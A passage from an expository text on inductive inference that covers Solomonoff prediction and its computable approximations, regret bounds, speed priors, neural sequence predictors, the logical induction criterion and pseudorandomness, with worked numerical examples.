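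Some doubts about the gold standard concern the ideal itself. Convergence with probability 1 permits exceptions, and Hutter and Muchnik showed that a Solomonoff predictor can fail to converge on some sequences that pass every standard algorithmic test for being fair coin flips. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends the result to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition, and considers it a further reason to doubt the predictor's status. These exceptions have a total probability of zero under the source in question, so they seem a much smaller defect than the one Putnam found in computable predictors.

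It is also unclear why M should be the standard when a simpler ideal is available. A mixture of all computable probability measures is also universally reliable, and unlike M it is a true probability measure. The usual reason to prefer M is that a program can approximate it from below. Sterkenburg questions whether this matters much, since M's forecasts can't be approximated in the same way and no rule for stopping the approximation preserves reliability. If we drop every demand for computability, the simpler mixture seems more natural.

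His main objection is that a suitable reference machine turns any computable predictor into a capped version of the ideal. For Laplace's rule, one can design a universal machine whose behavior depends on the first bit of its random input. If that bit is 0, the machine uses the rest of the input to generate bits with the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives. If it is 1, the machine waits a million steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. It can still run every program, so it is a legitimate reference machine. If the running time is capped at just under a million steps, only inputs that begin with 0 produce any output. For data short enough to fit within the cap, the capped forecasts are therefore those of Laplace's rule, apart from rounding.

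Sterkenburg concludes that the description "the field of machine learning is approaching the Solomonoff ideal" would be true whatever methods the field had developed, since some machine and some caps would fit them. The advice to "approximate the ideal" does not specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to aim at, or which approximations are better in the short run. Appealing to simplicity does not settle these choices, because every computable predictor favours simplicity by some measure. Each corresponds to a way of encoding data that gives shorter descriptions to the strings to which it assigns higher probability.

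Fixing an ordinary reference machine in advance would rule out the two-mode machine, but that choice needs an argument. Sterkenburg thinks that such arguments look very much like arguments for particular assumptions about the data, and that researchers would do better to examine those assumptions directly. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he doubts that anyone needed the theory to reach that advice.

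This may be slightly too harsh. The advice does favour the hybrid over Laplace's rule, since the hybrid converges wherever the rule does and also on 0101…, while losing at most one bit relative to it. The same preference applies whenever one predictor includes another in its mixture, but in most practical choices neither predictor includes the other. For example, Laplace's rule converges for a coin of any fixed bias but fails on 0101…, while a predictor that mixes only repeating patterns does the reverse. The full Solomonoff mixture covers both kinds of data, so it gives someone who can run only one of these predictors no reason to prefer either.

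## Loss compared with rival predictors

No program can match the ideal predictor, but any program's loss can be compared with that of other programs on the same data. A predictor that averages ten others with equal weights never has a total loss more than about 3.3 bits above that of the best of them. The same kind of guarantee holds for unequal weights and for infinitely many rivals.

### The regret bound

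That example used log loss, which is −log₂ p bits when a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so a predictor's total loss on a string x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability it gave to the whole string. Its regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's.

Suppose a mixture ξ gives each rival i a prior weight $w_i$, so that $\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)$. No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives the bound:

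$$-\log_2 \xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\bigr)\;\le\;-\log_2 w_i$$

Sterkenburg presents this as the sense in which a mixture is optimal, and the proof requires no assumptions about where the data come from. A rival with weight $2^{-100}$ can beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, which is 0.1 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols and 0.0001 over a million. In general the bound can't be tightened, because if all the other rivals give x probability zero, the regret is exactly −log₂ $w_i$.

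The guarantee is weak on short sequences. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to each binary symbol loses only 100 bits over the first 100 symbols, so even a perfect rival can't beat it by more than that. The weights must also sum to at most 1, so giving some rivals more weight leaves less for the others. With infinitely many rivals, no single number bounds the regret against all of them.

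In the Solomonoff mixture, a rival's weight depends on the length of its program. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states that the predictor makes fewer than N errors on an endless stream of bits from an N-bit program. A limit of about this size follows from the regret bound. The program has zero loss on its own output and a weight of about $2^{-N}$, so the mixture's total loss is at most about N bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss, because the predictor gave the bit that occurred a probability of at most one half. But the errors can come at any time, so nobody can tell when the last one has passed.

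Low regret is also a weaker property than convergence. Sterkenburg notes that we cannot expect a mixture to converge on a sequence whenever one of its members does. Suppose a rival gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at each step t from 2 onwards. The rival converges, but its total loss after n steps is log₂ n bits, which grows without limit. The bound allows the mixture to lose that much plus a constant, so the mixture could forecast one half at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever, and never converge.

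### Context tree weighting

The derivation works for any collection of rivals, and for some collections the mixture is computable. Suppose a program can list the rivals with their weights, and every rival always returns a forecast. The program can then find ξ(x) to within 0.001 by adding their weighted forecasts until the remaining weight is below 0.001, a stopping rule that the Solomonoff prior lacks.

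Adding rivals one at a time is usually far too slow. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, avoids this for rivals with limited memory. Each rival predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits, and the number it uses can depend on their values. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last two if it is a 0. These cases, called contexts, are the leaves of a binary tree, and each leaf has its own probability that the next bit is a 1.

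The prior over trees comes from coin flips, as Grau-Moya and colleagues set out. Starting with a single empty context, a coin decides whether to keep it or to split it in two by looking one bit further back. The same happens to each new context until it reaches length D. A tree with L contexts needs L − 1 splits and at most L decisions to stop, so its weight is at least $2^{-(2L-1)}$. The method also averages over all possible values of the probability in each context. By a standard inequality, this costs at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits for a context that has occurred m times. The regret against any source in the class is therefore at most

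$$(2L-1)+\sum_{s}\left(\tfrac12\log_2 m_s+1\right)\text{ bits,}$$

where the sum covers the contexts s that have occurred. If a source has eight contexts and each occurs 1,250 times in 10,000 bits, the bound is about 64 bits, or 0.0064 per symbol. The sequence 1010… needs only two contexts. Context tree weighting loses less than 14 bits on its first 1,000 symbols, while Laplace's rule loses about 1,005.

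The method also takes little compute. For D = 5 there are 458,330 trees, but a new bit affects the counts for only the six contexts of length 0 to 5 that precede it. For each context, the method stores the average of two numbers: the probability of the relevant data if the tree stops there, and the product of the values stored for the two longer contexts if it splits. Updating the six stored values, from the longest context to the shortest, gives the probability under the whole mixture. For D = 24, each new bit requires 25 updates.

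The diagonal argument still applies. A program that always writes the bit to which the method gives the lower probability needs hardly more time than the method itself. The resulting sequence does not contradict the regret bound, because no rule based on the last D bits generates it. The binary digits of π are a less contrived example. A short program generates them, so the Solomonoff predictions approach certainty. As far as anyone has found, the previous 24 digits don't help predict the next one, so context tree weighting's predictions should stay near one half, with a loss of about a bit per digit forever.

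### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different restriction in 2002. His speed prior keeps every program but gives less weight to slow ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, established how well such a prior predicts and how long it takes to compute. They also introduced a variant with a simpler definition:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

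Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. A program that takes 1,024 steps has the same weight as one that is ten bits longer and takes one step. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$, so it penalizes length twice as heavily.

Dividing by the running time makes the sum computable. Running every program of up to k bits for up to $2^k$ steps leaves out at most $2^{-k}$ from slower programs and at most 1/(k+1) from longer ones, because reading a longer program takes at least k+1 steps. These known bounds on the error shrink to zero as k grows, but the second shrinks very slowly. A string of n bits may have a probability of only about $2^{-n}$, and getting the error below that requires k to reach about $2^n$ and the number of steps about $2^{2^n}$. This is why Filan and colleagues can show only that doubly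 exponential time is enough for their variant, whereas Schmidhuber's prior needs at most exponential time.

The regret bound now includes the running time. If a program of |p| bits prints the first n symbols in t(n) steps, the variant's total loss on them is at most |p| + log₂ t(n). For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, the bound is about 120 bits after 1,000 symbols and 140 after a million, whereas the Solomonoff predictor's bound stays near 100. The average loss per symbol still goes to zero.

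Suppose a program can estimate a source's probabilities for n symbols of data in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, and the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. Then the variant speed prior's expected excess loss over a predictor that knows the source grows no faster than √(n log n). The proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior, which counts a program's length twice. On fair coin flips, the shortest program that prints the data usually has to contain them, so the double counting allows an extra bit of loss per symbol. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is false for his prior, but leave the question open.

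Both priors make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, so neither has a good approximation that runs in polynomial time. If one did, the builder's sequence would also take polynomial time to generate, and the predictor would err on every bit of it. Filan and colleagues remark that the speed priors and the Solomonoff prior all succeed on a class of sequences and therefore fall outside that class themselves. Schmidhuber's prior is a partial exception because it takes only polynomial time to compute along a polynomial-time sequence, so the builder's sequence must be one on which the prior is slow to compute.

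Filan and colleagues use a different approach, which Volodya Vovk took in 1989, for comparison. It fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and yields a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but the predictor can miss sources that need a larger polynomial limit.

| Predictor | Rivals it keeps up with | Cost of a forecast | Sequence built to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | rules based on the last D bits | about D + 1 updates | cheap to generate, but not by such a rule |
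| Vovk's predictor | simple sources within a fixed polynomial limit | polynomial | polynomial, but beyond that limit |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | polynomial-time sequences | at most exponential | computable, but not in polynomial time |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | polynomial-time sources, including random ones | at most doubly exponential | computable, but not in polynomial time |
| Solomonoff prior | all computable sources | not computable | not computable |

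### Approximating the ideal or replacing it

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe context tree weighting and the speed prior as approximations of Solomonoff induction. This is partly justified, because all of these predictors are mixtures and the same inequality provides their guarantees. Like the hybrid built on Laplace's rule, an equal mixture of context tree weighting and a speed prior loses at most one bit more than either, though it may take much more computing time. Adding further classes to the mixture leads towards the Solomonoff mixture.

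But no value of D is enough, because raising D adds only sources with a longer finite memory, and these never include the digits of π. Time limits cover more, since every computable sequence can be computed within some computable time limit, but no single program can enumerate all of those limits.

Regret seems to replace the old ideal as the standard for grading predictors. The bound for context tree weighting doesn't involve the Solomonoff prior, and would be just as useful if that prior had never been defined. Regret also avoids the objection that any predictor approximates the ideal for some choice of reference machine, because the rivals are fixed before the data arrive. But low regret doesn't show that the rivals were worth matching. For example, a mixture of limited-memory rules can have almost no regret on the digits of π and still predict them no better than guessing.

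### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Nobody writes large predictors as explicit mixtures. Engineers train neural networks, and several groups have asked whether the result resembles Solomonoff induction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to produce the resemblance deliberately. If each training sequence comes from a new source drawn at random from some prior, the Bayesian mixture under that prior achieves the lowest possible average log loss. So if the sources are random programs for a universal machine, a network trained well enough should forecast like a Solomonoff predictor with limits on program length and running time.

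Their machine had seven instructions and 200 memory cells, and it stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. These included transformers, the design behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The largest transformer had six layers, so these networks were tiny compared with today's language models.

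The paper couldn't compare the networks with the Solomonoff predictor, so it used an upper limit on that predictor's loss, the length in bits of the program that printed the string. It tightened the limit by removing redundant instructions from each program, but still calls it rather loose. All the networks had a lower average loss than this limit, which is a real achievement because calculating the limit requires the program and the networks saw only its output.

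However, the test can show only that a network predicts worse than the ideal, not that it predicts as well. Suppose the limit on the Solomonoff predictor's loss is 60 bits. A network that loses 70 bits on a string is certainly worse than the ideal on that string, but one that loses 45 could be better or worse, because the Solomonoff predictor might lose 55 bits or 30. The capped mixture that generated the data would be a better benchmark, since no predictor can have a lower average loss on that data. It is computable in principle but impractical to compute, because there are about $10^{42}$ sequences of just 50 instructions.

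Limited-memory sources allowed a sharper comparison, because context tree weighting has the lowest possible average loss on them. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, from trees up to 24 bits deep, the largest transformer matched the loss of context tree weighting and the largest LSTM came close. The researchers could measure fidelity to this ideal because it is a program they could run. The result does not show how the networks would handle a pattern that no such tree can express.

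On test sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers did badly, and the LSTMs did best on the limited-memory sources. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers' poor results may be due to how they encoded positions, since their training included no positions beyond 256. If so, a different encoding might fix the problem. But the theorems that make Solomonoff induction attractive concern what happens as a sequence grows, so doing badly on longer sequences is a serious flaw in an approximation to it.

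The networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they had learned. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers did better than a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, though the gain in accuracy was small. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction.

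### Claims about ordinary transformers

Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of sequence prediction. They report no new measurements, but cite proofs that a transformer can in principle emulate any Turing machine, and evidence that a large network with random initial weights contains smaller networks that would do nearly as well if trained alone. They argue that training resembles induction because it picks out the most relevant of many hypotheses that were there from the start.

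Young and Witbrock cite evidence against the proposal from experiments by Delétang and colleagues, in which transformers generalized well on tasks that need only finite memory and worse on tasks that need a stack or tape. Emulating every Turing machine also requires unlimited numerical precision, which real networks lack. Young and Witbrock therefore consider the fallback hypothesis that transformers behave like mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite automata.

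The fallback looks more promising, because one can compute a mixture of small automata and compare a transformer with it. Testing the original claim requires a way to tell which of two networks is closer to the Solomonoff predictor. Lower test loss would not show this, since a predictor specialized for the test data can have a lower loss than the ideal. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) is more cautious. It finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, and notes that the convergence theorem for the ideal does not automatically extend to transformers.

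### Simplicity bias

Other researchers have compared networks with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It is uncomputable for much the same reason as the Solomonoff prior. The best-known experiment is by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published in a journal in 2025).

Sterkenburg describes an experiment in which researchers used a simple type of network that computes Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. They set the network's weights at random many times, without any training, and recorded how often each function came up. They measured each function's complexity with a method based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated segments. A function's frequency roughly halved with each extra bit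 of complexity on this measure, and the way the researchers drew the random weights made little difference. They suggest that this bias toward simple functions may help explain why trained networks generalize well, if real data are simple in the same sense.

The experiment therefore used a compressor for the comparison. A Lempel–Ziv code can show that a string is simple but never that it is complex, because it can miss a short program that generates the string, as it does with the digits of π. This means the experiment can't distinguish a network biased towards short programs from one biased towards repetitive strings. The strings are also short. A function of seven inputs, for example, is a table of 128 bits, and changing the reference machine can alter its Kolmogorov complexity by more than that.

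Mingard and colleagues claim only an "interesting qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but regards this bias as one more particular assumption about data, not a substitute for a universal one. That seems right, but the result is still informative about networks, whether or not Kolmogorov complexity is relevant.

Some later work uses proofs instead of a compressor. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a strong bias towards short programs. It credits Jacot (2025) with a closely related equivalence between the size of a network's weights and the size of a logic circuit. It also acknowledges that its result depends, as usual, on the choice of programming language. If the smallest possible weights do correspond to Kolmogorov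 complexity, no procedure can be sure of finding them, and the weights that training actually reaches give only another upper limit on that complexity.

### Close on average

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, most directly challenge the idea that trained networks inherit the ideal's guarantees. They start from the same theory as Grau-Moya and colleagues, but suppose that training stops a little short of the best possible average loss. They then ask how much of the regret bound still holds if the shortfall is η bits over a whole sequence.

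Averaged over sources drawn from the training prior, the trained predictor's total squared error exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most about 0.69η. But for a single source of weight w, the excess can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

A predictor can nearly match the mixture's average loss and still do far worse on a particular sequence. Suppose a sequence begins with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The predictor copies the mixture's forecasts, except that after this opening it assigns one half for each of the next 10,485 forecasts along the sequence. Each change adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the one case in a million where the opening occurs, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On that sequence, however, the predictor loses 10,485 bits on the changed forecasts. If the sequence's source has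 a weight near $2^{-20}$, the exact mixture would lose only about 20 bits on the whole sequence.

Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and they say they checked them. This argument is short enough to verify by hand. Tests on random sequences would probably miss such a fault. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 6,000 sequences, and the chance that at least one of 6,000 random sequences has that opening is below 1%.

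The construction shows only what is possible when the average shortfall is small, and real trained networks may well spread their errors more evenly. But the regret bound was appealing because it holds for every rival on every sequence, and a low average loss can't establish that.

Li and Teng's remedy is to give an important family of sources a fixed share of the training data. With a share of 1%, the excess error on that family is of order 100η plus a modest constant, however rare the family was before. This protects the family as a whole rather than each source in it, and someone has to identify the family in advance. Changing the reference machine is harder to guard against. If translating programs between two machines takes up to c bits, the bound for a predictor trained on one and tested on the other grows with $4^c\eta$, so c = 10 multiplies η by about a million.

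## How far the logical induction criterion can be checked

The logical induction criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as daily prices for shares that are worth a dollar if a sentence is true. A trader exploits these prices if its net worth is bounded below but unbounded above across all days and plausible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and a trader's net worth in a world is the money it has received minus the money it has paid, plus what its shares would pay there. A world is plausible on a given day if it is consistent with basic logic and with what a deductive process has proved by that day. The deductive process might be a theorem prover that works from a fixed set of axioms, the reasoner's theory. A reasoner meets the criterion, and is then a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficiently computable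 if a program can work out its order for day n in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

Checking the logical induction criterion could mean proving that an algorithm meets it, catching a reasoner that violates it, or finding out how good a reasoner's current probabilities are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one algorithm meets the criterion. The criterion is much less useful for the other two tasks, because every finite record of prices is compatible with meeting it.

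### How the construction works

Each day, the algorithm's "budgeter" limits the losses of each of many traders, its "trading firm" merges them into one trader, and its "market maker" searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

A trader's order is a function of the day's prices, and it must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the order. Suppose there is one sentence, and that at price p the trader buys d(p) shares, where a negative number means selling. The market maker considers a rule that adds the order to the price and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

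$$p\;\mapsto\;\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;p+d(p))\bigr)$$

Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price that the rule leaves unchanged. At that price the trader either does nothing, buys at a dollar or sells at zero, so it can't gain whether the sentence is true or false. The same argument works for any finite number of sentences.

For example, suppose a share pays $1 if a sentence is true, and the trader buys 0.7 − p shares at a price of p dollars. The trader stops trading at 70 cents, so that is the fixed point. In other cases the fixed point may be irrational, so the market maker searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n in any world. At 60 cents the trader buys a tenth of a share and gains 4 cents if the sentence is true. The limit on day 5 is about 3.1 cents, so the market maker rejects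 60 cents, but it can accept 65 cents, where the possible gain is 1.75 cents. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and 65 cents fails too. The limits for all days add up to at most a dollar.

A discontinuous trader would defeat this method. If it bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price, it could gain at least 50 cents whatever price the market maker set.

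The budgeter takes a trader and a loss limit of b dollars. If the trader's net worth has already fallen to −b in some world that was plausible at the time, the budgeter cancels all its further trades. Otherwise it scales down the day's order as far as necessary to stay within the limit. Suppose a trader with a limit of 1 dollar is down 60 cents in some plausible world, and its new order could lose another 80 cents there. Only 40 cents of the limit remain, so the budgeter halves the order. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a large enough limit leaves it unaffected.

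The trading firm needs a list of all the efficient traders, but no program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The firm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs the program in each pair for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, that entry doesn't trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones. On day n the firm includes the first n entries, each in copies with loss limits of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. The copy of entry k with limit b has weight $2^{-k-b}$, so entry k has a total weight of $2^{-k}$.

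Suppose the first trader on the list buys 0.7 − p shares and the second buys 0.1 − p, and no loss limit affects either. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so at 50 cents the first trader's copies buy a tenth of a share in total, the second's sell a tenth, and the merged order is zero. If the sentence is true, the first trader's copies gain 5 cents and the second's lose 5 cents. A trader that keeps losing eventually exhausts its loss limits one after another, and so loses its influence on prices.

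If some efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would too, and that copy's gains would grow without bound. The firm holds a fixed fraction of those gains, and all the other copies together can cost it at most 2 dollars, so the firm's total gain would also grow without bound. But the market maker keeps that total below a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

"Logical Induction" proves that its own construction meets the criterion, but the proof doesn't provide a test for other algorithms. Suppose a program copies the construction's prices while simulating a Turing machine, and switches to pricing every sentence at 50 cents forever if the machine halts. The program meets the criterion if and only if the machine never halts. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can decide which pricing algorithms meet the criterion.

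### What a record of prices can show

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Suppose someone replaces the prices for the first thousand days with zeros, and a trader exploits the altered sequence. One can build a second trader that trades at the original prices but uses zeros written into its program wherever the first trader would use those early prices. From day 1,001 onwards both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount. The second trader therefore exploits the original inductor, which is impossible.

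Any finite record could therefore be the start of a logical inductor, since the prices from the construction could continue it. It could also be the start of a reasoner that fails the criterion, if every later price were 50 cents. An auditor might find a trader that has made a million dollars without risking more than one. That would be a good reason to distrust the reasoner, but it wouldn't be a violation of the criterion.

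An auditor who can read the program can sometimes prove from the code that it fails the criterion, without seeing any prices. If the code obviously prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever, a short proof shows that a trader can exploit it by buying a share every day. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, makes a similar point about randomness, which is also a property of an infinite sequence that no finite sample can certify.

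The particular algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does satisfy a limit that an auditor could see broken, although they don't present it as a standard. The firm never gains as much as a dollar, and the other copies can't lose it more than 2 dollars, so the copy of trader k with loss limit b must always satisfy

$$\text{net worth}\;<\;3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}\text{ dollars.}$$

The bound on a trader's gains holds on every day and in every plausible world. It resembles the regret bound for mixtures of predictors, because a trader with less weight can gain more. With a limit of 1 dollar, the twentieth trader on the list can gain at most about 6.3 million dollars.

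The list is arbitrary, and a useful trader may be far down it. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program could be near position $2^{100}$. Even if the weights were based on program length instead, the cap for such a trader would exceed $10^{30}$ dollars. The cap is also a property of this algorithm and not of the criterion, since changing a few days' prices can break the cap without violating the criterion.

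### Whether today's probabilities are any good

The user's position is worse than the auditor's, because even a proof that the algorithm passes doesn't show when its prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor whose theory can describe computations. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while also searching, across ever smaller margins, for a later day on which the price was too low. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough, because Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to something below a dollar. The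 two searches would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

This rules out a general deadline, though there may be deadlines for particular families of sentences. The cap on gains can limit how many times a trader profits from underpriced theorems, but it doesn't give a date by which the prices improve. Suppose the twentieth trader watches a sequence of theorems that are easy to write down but slow to prove. Whenever the day's theorem costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys a share, then waits for the proof before buying again. Each purchase eventually gains at least 10 cents, so the cap allows about 63 million of them. But each wait lasts until the proof arrives, and the inductor may underprice any number of other theorems in the meantime.

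A user can still look for obvious faults, such as two contradictory claims both priced at 90 cents, or compare past prices with how the claims were later settled. These checks are sensible, but they test the user's own requirements rather than the criterion, which allows bad prices on any finite number of days.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues say the running time of their algorithm is underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how quickly those prices converge, but leave the form of this trade-off as an open problem.

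The methods in the construction are slow. The market maker finds its prices by brute force. With only 20 sentences in the merged order, a search over whole-cent prices would have about $10^{40}$ combinations to try, and for each one it would have to consider up to a million ways of making the sentences true or false. Better search methods may exist, but the paper doesn't look for them. It says that "logical inductors are not intended for practical use", and compares them to Solomonoff's theory rather than to working inference algorithms. A user also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it has no mechanism for allocating computation among questions.

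No amount of engineering can make a logical inductor produce its prices in polynomial time if its theory can describe computations. Suppose one did. For each day n there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. An efficient trader could run the pricing program itself, then buy a share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader submits a fixed order that doesn't depend on the posted price. Each trade gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. If the trader waits for each sentence to be settled before trading again, it never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits the prices.

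### The choice of traders

The same argument shows that no computable reasoner could pass if the class contained every computable trader, because one of those traders would run the reasoner's own program. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to traders. Svozil proves a counterpart for ordinary price series, in which a trader that has the program generating the prices can calculate each move in advance and profit at every step.

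Many classes of traders lie between these extremes. The construction works for any class that a program can list, provided every trader on the list always returns an order. Allowing traders exponential time, for instance, would force the prices to reflect patterns that take exponential time to generate. The reasoner would then need more than exponential time, by the argument just given. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Linear-time traders would also work, although the resulting market would lose some of the properties that they prove.

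The logical induction criterion uses polynomial-time traders because polynomial time has convenient closure properties. A trader that runs one polynomial-time program on the output of another is still a polynomial-time trader, and many of the proofs build traders from simpler parts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* says that the choice "is not crucial to the definition". It is probably best seen as a convention, because a trader that needs $n^{100}$ steps counts as efficient although nobody could run it beyond the first day or two, and "day n" has no fixed length in real time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still defines logical induction by polynomial-time traders with bounded risk.

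### The choice of deductive process

The criterion is also relative to a deductive process, which determines when the traders' bets are settled. Shares are valued in all plausible worlds, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1 even if the sentence has neither a proof nor a refutation. If shares instead paid out only when a proof appeared, the prices would only forecast provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out.

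Under this rule, a reasoner that knows more than the deductive process can fail the criterion because of prices that are correct. Suppose the process refutes the nth in a sequence of false sentences only on day 10n, and until then allows all the unrefuted ones to be true together. A reasoner with a faster method works out that each sentence is false and prices the nth at exactly zero on day n, so a trader can collect one share a day for free. By day 1,000 the process has refuted 100 of the sentences, and in some plausible world the other 900 shares are worth 900 dollars. This value grows without limit while the trader risks nothing, so the trader exploits the prices and the reasoner fails the criterion.

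Prices fail in the same way if they approach zero very quickly, because the trader can then buy every share for a limited total. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences go to zero slowly enough that buying every share would eventually exhaust any budget.

One could try to fix this by counting only gains that are certain in every plausible world, but the proof that logical inductors never become certain of unprovable sentences relies on a trader whose gains are merely possible. The trader buys shares in a sentence that the theory can't refute, at lower and lower prices, and profits only in the worlds where the sentence is true. On any given day, a sentence that will be refuted later can look exactly like one that never will be, so counting possible gains, which prevents certainty that the second kind is false, also penalizes early certainty that the first kind is false.

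A faster deductive process would rule out the problematic worlds sooner, and the reasoner in the example would meet the criterion if each refutation arrived on the day of the trade. So whether a sequence of prices meets the criterion can depend on the speed of the deductive process, which is separate from the reasoner.

### Other standards for logical uncertainty

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different standard in 2016, the optimal polynomial-time estimator. Questions come at random from a specified distribution, and an estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has an appreciably lower average squared error. The permitted gap shrinks as the questions get larger. This standard measures accuracy directly and needs no traders or deductive process, but someone has to specify the distribution. It also applies only in the long run, so an estimator can give bad answers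 at finitely many question sizes and still be optimal.

Inductive coherence is an earlier, weaker standard that logical induction implies. It requires the probability of a contradiction to go to zero. If each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence on day n must converge. And in an efficiently computable sequence of sentence triples, if exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, the sum of the triple's probabilities must approach 1 along the sequence. These conditions are easier to state than the trading criterion, but a finite record can't violate them either, because all three concern limits.

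Garrabrant and colleagues suggest several further variations. In one, traders would see random truth values drawn according to the reasoner's probabilities instead of the prices. In another, the sentences would describe the pixels of a webcam image, so that one system would learn about mathematics and the physical world together. Neither change would make the criterion testable in finite time.

A testable version would have to be less general. Suppose the firm contains only a thousand specified traders, each with equal weight and a loss limit of 1 dollar. None of them can then ever gain more than 2,000 dollars, by the same reasoning as for the earlier cap. An auditor could run all thousand against the posted prices and report a breach on the day it happened. The market maker would still have to find its prices, which might take a lot of computation, but it would do so for the same thousand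 traders every day instead of a growing list. Such a reasoner could miss any pattern that none of the thousand traders can profit from, much as a mixture of limited-memory predictors fails to predict the digits of π.

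## Other standards defined by limited testers

Logical induction uses traders as limited testers, and other standards follow the same pattern. Each involves something nobody can produce or observe, such as a truly random string or a patient's true chance of survival, and a substitute that a program can compute. The substitute is judged by whether any tester from a stated class can tell it from the real thing, rather than by how far apart the two are.

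### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, made "looks random" precise with a prediction test, which a generator passes if no efficient algorithm that sees the bits so far can guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time.

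Andrew Yao's version allows every efficient test, not just prediction. It uses a general definition that Goldreich (2000), in *Pseudorandomness*, sets out. Two sequences of distributions $X_n$ and $Y_n$ are computationally indistinguishable if, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm A and every positive polynomial p,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(X_n)=1]-\Pr[A(Y_n)=1]\bigr|<\frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for all large enough n. For a generator, $X_n$ is its output on a random n-bit seed, and $Y_n$ is a truly random string of the same length.

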